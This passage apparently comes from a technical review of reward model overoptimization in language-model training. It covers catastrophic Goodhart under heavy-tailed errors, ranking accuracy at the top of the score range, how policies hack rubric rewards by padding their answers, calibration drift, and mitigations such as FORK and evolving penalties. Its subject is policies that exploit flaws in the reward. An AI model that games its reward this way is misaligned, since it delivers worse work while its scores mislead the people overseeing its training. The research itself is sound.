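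| Familiarity only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model and familiarity | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the cautious score removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. These results reflect the weakness of the reward model on those tasks as much as the strength of the method.

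Some of the benefit may also come from the format of the answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored an instruction on how to present the final number, which Yu and colleagues think made it look unfamiliar. Such a penalty can't distinguish an unusual mistake from an unusually good solution, so it could hinder a policy that has to find something new.

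### Errors with heavy tails

How rare the largest errors are matters as well as how large they are on average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, that is, if

exp(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

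A bell curve has a light tail. A power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ has a heavy one.

Suppose the value V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X is independent of V. If X follows the same bell curve, outputs with a score of at least 30 have an average value of about 15. If X follows the power law, their average value is about 0.1. An extreme score under the power law almost always comes from an enormous error, so it provides almost no information about value. As the cut-off rises further, the average value approaches that of an output chosen at random.

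A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. A policy could behave normally most of the time but, with probability 1/x, produce outputs with an error above x. This would raise the average score by 1 to 1.5 in every row of the table, but the KL divergence required depends on the tail of the error distribution.

| Error above | New probability | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
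| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

When errors follow a power law, a policy can reach a given average score with less KL divergence by exploiting larger errors, because it can produce them less often and they were not extremely rare under the starting policy. A policy can therefore reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Since it hardly differs from the starting policy, its true value hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

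With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in the score. If the errors are also independent of value, and value has no upper limit, the true value at the KL-penalized optimum grows without bound as β falls. This result depends on independence. In one of the paper's examples, the true value, V, follows a bell curve, and errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1. The errors have light tails and average zero at every value of V. But the outputs with extreme scores all come from that middle range, because errors are large enough only there. As the score rises, the average value of these outputs approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0).

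To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. So did the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens, but the shape of Starling's distribution on such strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, the same as best-of-n with n of about 1.7 million, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

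The tests therefore gave no clear sign of heavy tails, though they covered only a tiny part of all possible texts and measured the tail of the score rather than the error. If errors are usually light-tailed, the decline Gao's group measured probably comes from dependence between error and value. Optimizing for the score may activate reward model features that correlate with bad answers.

Engineers can rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that this creates a new error when the true value has heavy tails. A trading program with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't improve the ranking. The reward model that ranked the worst 5% of outputs highest had scores between 0 and 1, and best-of-64 still selected some of the worst outputs.

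### Separating excellent from good

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated which errors matter most at the KL-penalized optimum. They assume that scores and true values are both evenly spread between 0 and 1. If v(s) is the true value of outputs with a score of s, the average value after optimization is

∫ v(s) · exp(s/β) ds / ∫ exp(s/β) ds, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

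The exponential puts more weight on high scores as β falls. The top tenth of scores has 15% of the weight when β is 1, 63% when β is 0.1 and 99% when β is 0.02.

The table applies the formula to four reward models. The first three follow patterns in the paper, and the fourth is the earlier example with misplaced outputs. For a given β, the KL divergence is the same in every row.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = 0.1 | Value at β = 0.02 |
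|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 75% | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 75% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Places the worst 5% above the rest | 90.5% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

With weak optimization, the four are almost equally good. With strong optimization, errors in the worst half don't reduce the gain, while the same errors in the best half remove almost all of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model mainly needs to rank the best outputs correctly.

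The last row needs more careful wording. The true value of the highest-*scoring* outputs is what matters, and these may include terrible outputs. A test that compared only excellent answers with good ones would not reveal terrible outputs with high scores.

This is a strong argument for sharpness at the top of the range. If a reward model ranked the best half of outputs correctly above the rest but gave them all the same score, even the strongest optimization would stop at an average of 0.75. To get further, the policy needs a signal that separates excellent outputs from good ones. But a tie still leaves the policy at 0.75, while reversing the order within that half takes it back to about 0.5.

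Zhang and colleagues tried to create this separation with *rubrics*, weighted checklists like those in HealthBench. Two strong answers often meet the same criteria and tie, so the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of such answers and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. In a medical example, the new criterion was whether the answer said the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

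They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. The "good" answers came from a weaker Gemini model, the "great" answers from a stronger one, and the diverse pairs from a wider set of strong models. The table gives the results in medicine. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on a separate sample of training prompts, with ties counted as errors.

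| Rubrics | Win rate | HealthBench score | Agreement on stronger answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

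Better pairs improved the rubrics mostly on stronger answers, where improvement matters according to the theory, and the trained policies improved too. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the win rates, so both may reflect the same errors. The HealthBench scores are more independent evidence because they use experts' criteria. However, accuracy at the highest scores doesn't fully explain which policy is best, since the diverse pairs produced the best policy but slightly lower agreement on stronger answers than the four great pairs alone.

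### Rubrics that reward additions

Later work on rubrics found policies that scored higher but wrote worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to check its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

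Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training checker. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak checker often gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a claim the answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic.

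On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not show this decline. To detect it without the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

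A strong checker solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges who saw only the question and the answers preferred the original model. Training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The mix of criteria in the rubrics probably explains much of this. In RubricHub, the dataset used for this training, 90.2% of the criteria require an answer to include something, and only 8.6% require it to leave something out. So an extra sentence may earn credit and seldom loses any, even if it is wrong or unnecessary.

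Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same data and found that the policy trained with the usual rubric reward beat the original model in only 10.6% of medical comparisons. They describe this reward as measuring *recall*, the weighted share of desired content that an answer includes. Their method, FORK, adds *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combines the two with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

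Suppose two answers are graded on ten equally important criteria. The first meets nine criteria in 20 sentences, and the second meets eight in ten sentences. In each answer, eight sentences are necessary and correct. The ordinary reward scores the first answer higher, 0.9 to 0.8, but the harmonic mean of recall and precision, weighted equally, scores the second higher, 0.80 to 0.55.

With FORK, the win rate against the original model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical test set, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench prompts. The policy covered about as many criteria as before in much shorter answers. Recall was therefore a useful part of the signal, but its errors grew once the policy learned to write longer answers.

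These results contradict *Chasing the Tail* less directly than they seem to. Zhang's group started from a base model that lost about nine in ten medical comparisons with Qwen3-8B, so that model could gain a lot from more complete answers. The model in the 2026 experiments had already learned to follow instructions, and may have had less to gain from completeness and more to lose from padding. Still, adding criteria sharpens a reward only along the dimensions they describe. If two excellent answers differ mainly in how much irrelevant material they contain, a longer list of things to include won't rank them correctly.

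### Why calibration lapses

Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's on held-out pairs. The proxy and gold scores still diverged under optimization.

For a single prompt, best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum select responses by score alone. A reward model that was calibrated at every score would therefore stay calibrated after selection, as click predictions do under the same condition.

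An ordinary test checks only a sample of scores, so it can miss errors in the highest ones. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's outputs are worthless but get the highest scores. A test on 1,000 outputs would include about one of them, which would barely affect the measured calibration error. Best-of-10 would select such an output 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, best-of-1,000 about 63% and best-of-10,000 almost always. Testing the outputs that best-of-n selects, instead of typical ones, would reveal the error much sooner.

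Training adds a second problem because it changes the mix of answers at a given score. Each update alters parameters that affect many outputs, so features that are easy to learn spread faster than others with the same reward. Suppose a reward model gives each answer in a group a 90% chance of being correct. Of these answers, 99% are genuine attempts, which are right 91% of the time, and 1% use a trick and are always wrong, so the 90% prediction is accurate for the group. If the trick spreads to 60% of the group, only 36% of the answers are correct, but the reward model still gives each one a 90% chance.

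Engineers can respond by collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If the PPO formula holds with the same constants in each round, and distances add across rounds, splitting a distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits they found in the policy's outputs, but reward hacking still occurred. Their own method, Dynalize, updates a list of penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for habits the reward model seems to reward, and can add a penalty for one of them. A judge then checks every new output against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5.

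| Training reward | Counseling benchmark: peak | Counseling benchmark: final | Writing benchmark: peak | Writing benchmark: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised both peaks and reduced the later decline, but they work only once a habit is common enough for the language model to detect. Replies that began with "Okay" spread as quickly as they had without the method until the list included a penalty for them.
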